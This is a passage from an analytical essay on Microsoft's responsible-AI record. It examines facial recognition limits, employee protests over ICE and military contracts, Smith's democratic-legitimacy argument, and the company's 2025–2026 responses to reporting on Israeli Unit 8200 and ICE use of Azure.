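Owen Larter of Microsoft later told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, "We do make our facial recognition available for law enforcement and security uses," according to the record on openparliament.ca. He added that such sales go through the Sensitive Uses review when they meet one of its tests, and that they need both internal safeguards and regulation. His statement is consistent with Smith's promise if he meant police outside the United States, but he did not make that distinction in his answer.

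Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard ended the use of automated tools that infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The ACLU of Washington had warned in 2018 about systems that could supposedly tell whether someone was angry or happy. By 2023 Microsoft required customers for some sensitive services to apply for access and disclose how they planned to use them. It could turn down uses that were not on its approved list, which gives it more control than the encouragement it promised in 2018.

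In 2024 PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, covered a further Microsoft ban on police departments using facial recognition. One person it interviewed rejected the claim that the technology is less accurate for certain races. He said that trustworthy third parties now test the tools, and that certain states let police agencies use only software with at least 98% accuracy across all demographic groups. Smith and Browne had asked for independent testing, but a minimum accuracy requirement goes beyond what Smith was willing to support in 2018. If the systems are now that accurate, Microsoft's original reason for refusing the California police is much weaker, and the company needs a different one to justify keeping the ban.

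## Immigration, military and foreign government customers

When Smith explained Microsoft's ethics in public, he often talked about facial recognition sales the company had refused, but its employees mostly protested about government customers it kept. In 2018 they objected to its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the US military, and later to its sales to the Israeli military. Smith defended the two American customers. In 2025 he cut off part of the Israeli work, for a reason that closely resembled what employees had told him in 2018.

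### The ICE contract

The dispute began with a Microsoft marketing post, *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018). Microsoft announced that January that ICE had approved Azure Government, the company's cloud computing service for public agencies, for ICE's most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft wrote that the approval could help ICE use deep learning, a form of AI, "to accelerate facial recognition and identification", and that it was "proud to support this work".

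The post resurfaced on social media in June, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the border. An employee deleted the passage about ICE, and Microsoft restored it after a reporter asked about it, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE*. The company called the deletion a mistake and admitted it would no longer word the post that way. ICE could buy Microsoft's facial recognition service, but the company did not believe the agency had used it for anything related to separating families.

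On 19 June more than 100 employees signed an open letter to Nadella, which Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* printed in full. They made three demands:

- Microsoft should cancel the contract, worth $19.4 million.
- It should publish and enforce a policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law.
- It should commit to transparency and review for its contracts with government agencies, in the United States and abroad.

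That evening Jason Zander, the vice president in charge of Azure, told staff that Microsoft was moving ICE's mail, calendar, messaging and document management to the cloud. He said the work involved no AI or facial recognition. Gizmodo said this did not fit the January post, but both could be accurate, since the post described what Azure would allow ICE to do and Zander described what ICE was doing with it. In July Smith repeated that ICE was not using the contract for facial recognition "at all", though the evidence for this comes from Microsoft.

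Nadella called the border policy "cruel and abusive", GeekWire reported, but he kept the contract (Bach 2018, *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation*). In October 2019, a month after Smith and Browne's book came out, employees circulated another letter, this time supporting a campaign for GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, to cancel its own ICE contract (Bergen and Bass 2019, *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract*).

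Google employees had more success against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 of them signed a letter opposing it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) counts Maven as a success and puts the ICE letters among campaigns with less clear results. It attributes much of the employees' influence to the scarcity of AI specialists, whom companies cannot easily replace. If Zander described the ICE work correctly, it didn't need AI specialists, which may be one reason the Microsoft letter achieved less.

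No source connects the Aether Committee with the ICE contract. Smith defended the contract and praised the committee's advice on facial recognition in the same post, but he did not claim that the committee had examined the contract. It may never have had occasion to, because the Sensitive Uses review covered AI applications and the contract involved an email system. The employees' third demand, which called for review of government contracts whatever the product, would have closed this gap.

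### "No one elected us"

Smith and Browne discuss the dispute in their chapter on facial recognition. In the passage Cosson quotes, Smith writes that it seemed "not just odd but undemocratic" to want technology companies to police the government. Voters can remove a president whose border policy they dislike, but not the president of Microsoft. In his July 2018 post for Microsoft, Smith wrote that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow, so he wanted laws that would outlast any one administration.

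The employees' letter contains a good answer to the objection that withdrawing would be undemocratic. They asked Microsoft to stop helping ICE, because "we refuse to be complicit", and did not ask it to decide what the agency could do. ICE would have kept all its legal powers and could have bought email from another company. Smith himself had warned that governments would keep buying from other companies if one withdrew. If so, Microsoft's departure would hardly have overruled the voters.

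His argument is stronger when the customer has no other supplier. If the few companies able to run a large agency's computer systems all refused to serve it, they could block a policy that voters had chosen, and voters could not remove those companies. Switching off a service an agency already depends on is also closer to policing than declining a new order is. But the argument is weaker when a policy falls on people who cannot vote, such as most of the migrant parents at the border.

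Smith's appeal to elected government also fails to explain Microsoft's other decisions. Microsoft refused to sell the California police facial recognition for traffic stops, although they too answer to elected officials. Smith could defend both that refusal and supplying calendar software on the grounds that a false match at the roadside can get an innocent person detained, while a calendar can't. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how much harm a service might do, not on who won an election. Cosson, who is sympathetic to Smith, observes that companies were largely left to set limits on facial recognition anyway.

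The employees wanted Microsoft to drop any agency that violated human rights law, whatever the agency was buying. Microsoft preferred to judge each use of its technology, which let it supply an agency's email but refuse the same agency facial recognition. This approach avoids cutting off harmless services, but it works only if Microsoft knows what its customers are doing.

### The US military

Reviewers of the book did not discuss what it says about selling to the US military. Smith had set out his position eleven months before publication, in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). Microsoft was then bidding for JEDI, a project to rebuild the Defense Department's computing, from the Pentagon to field support for troops. Smith wrote that the company had "readily decided" to bid. Associated Press (2018) reported that he and Nadella had discussed military work with employees the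 day before, and that he conceded some were still uneasy.

Smith argued that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, and that Microsoft could do more good by staying involved. AI raises hard questions about autonomous weapons, and he did not expect governments to answer them wisely if the people who best understood the technology withdrew. He noted that civilian authorities control the American military, which relates to the earlier argument about elected government. In Lisbon that November, he told Cheddar, a news network, that the company would be "more persuasive if we're engaged". He reminded the interviewer that Microsoft had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration.

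The lawsuits are decent evidence that Microsoft will oppose a government it sells to. They do not show that the sales made it more persuasive, since a company can sue without holding a defence contract. Smith's post also gives no example of the military changing a plan on Microsoft's advice. MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military* quotes him later promising the military "all the technology we create. Full stop" at the Reagan National Defense Forum. That promise weakened his case, because a supplier that commits to withholding nothing has less to bargain with.

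Employees who objected could ask to move to another team. This spared them work they thought wrong, but gave them no say in whether Microsoft did it. Google, by contrast, dropped out of the bidding for JEDI that same October.

Smith did not mention the Aether Committee in his post. In 2020, however, VentureBeat reported that the committee had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on Defense Department contracts. The report summarised a study from the University of California, Berkeley, based partly on interviews with leaders including Horvitz. VentureBeat's report is the only evidence linking Aether with policy on any of the customers that employees protested about, and it gives neither the date of the policy nor its terms. The policy may only have specified whom sales staff should consult, but if it ruled out some kinds of military work, "full stop" was an exaggeration.

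VentureBeat also mentioned the committee's part in policy on facial recognition at a federal prison. If this was the prison Smith described at Stanford, it did not belong to the California agency he had turned down, although Microsoft's training material might suggest that it did.

### An Israeli intelligence unit on Azure

In May 2025, after employees had complained for months about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people there. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft confirmed that it sold Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation. It had also given the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages after the attack of 7 October 2023, approving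 some requests and denying others. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' cloud services.

On 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call challenged that conclusion by reporting that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped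 officers plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

The reporters traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. They wrote that Nadella had supported building a separate, customised area of Azure for the unit. Microsoft replied that the meeting concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended for ten minutes. It also said that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services, and that claims that its leaders had supported such a project were false. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all.

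Microsoft's next findings are hard to reconcile with the military's denial. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a second review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including that the defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and used AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some services for one unit, which Smith did not name. He said the company does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms forbid this use.

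"Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer," Smith wrote. In 2018 the employees had asked him to use that freedom against ICE. Israel also has an elected government, but Smith did not suggest that disabling its services in 2025 was undemocratic. He could fairly defend that decision by saying that Microsoft was only enforcing terms its customer had accepted. That defence does not support the argument in the book, because Microsoft writes those terms and could have written stricter ones for ICE.

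### What Microsoft could see

Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and wrote that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its promise to respect customers' privacy. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, criticized the company because a newspaper had found the misuse after Microsoft's own human rights checks had failed to.

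Privacy only partly explains that failure. The law firm Covington & Burling, which conducted the second review, did not look at the ministry's data either. It worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and still found supporting evidence. Some of those records must have existed in May, since the unit's project was already years old. The first reviewers were asking whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, and may not have known which unit or data centre to examine. Once the reporters had supplied those details, Microsoft could find evidence in its own records.

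Microsoft closed the case in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts, and further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It had already given employees a way to report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish.

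Microsoft also promised to examine how it manages security clearances in certain countries. It did not explain the problem, but one possibility is that an engineer with a foreign clearance may learn how an intelligence agency uses Azure and be legally barred from telling anyone at headquarters. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the project's purpose, if not an exact description, and that the purpose was easy to work out.

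Neither the summary nor Smith's message to staff mentions the Aether Committee or the Office of Responsible AI. Lawyers directed the investigations, and a group called Trusted Technology runs the reporting channel. Microsoft refers to an existing review of national security contracts but does not say who carries it out. The Sensitive Uses review should have covered any AI that Unit 8200 used to analyse intercepted calls, because of the threat to privacy. It might not have covered storage alone, much as it might not have covered ICE's email in 2018. No source shows whether anyone submitted the project for review.

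Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the September decision "an important first step". But with five partner groups, Human Rights Watch also asked Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the final summary because nobody had examined the military's data and the summary omitted staff departures at Microsoft Israel. EFF, the digital rights group, discussed reports that Microsoft had fired its general manager for Israel and complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason.

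Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI. In August 2026, a year after protesters camped at its headquarters, organisers were still demanding that it cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). In its summary, Microsoft cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor. If the ministry did so, Smith was right in 2018 that one company's refusal does not stop a government. The refusal still ended Microsoft's part in storing that data, which is closer to what the ICE letter had asked for.

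### ICE's growing use of Azure

In February 2026 the Guardian and its two partners reported on ICE's use of Microsoft's technology, again using leaked documents. The agency stored about 400 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in July 2025 and almost 1,400 by January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples*. Arrests and deportations were increasing, and the agency's budget and workforce had grown quickly. The documents also showed that ICE used Microsoft's AI tools to search and analyse its data, according to CE Report's *Microsoft employees voice ethical concerns over ICE contracts*.

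According to Singh's report for Reuters, Microsoft responded on 18 February that it provided ICE with cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools, and that it did not think the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

The documents do not list what kinds of data ICE was storing, so the increase alone is weak evidence of surveillance, since a larger agency also produces more email and case files. The AI tools matter more, because in 2018 Zander reassured employees that the ICE contract involved no AI. If officers now use AI to search records when deciding whom to deport, that use could affect people's legal status and therefore require a Sensitive Uses review, but the coverage of the leak does not mention one. Microsoft's confidence about ICE has the same weakness as its May 2025 statement about Gaza, because its privacy commitments prevent it from checking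 the customer's data.
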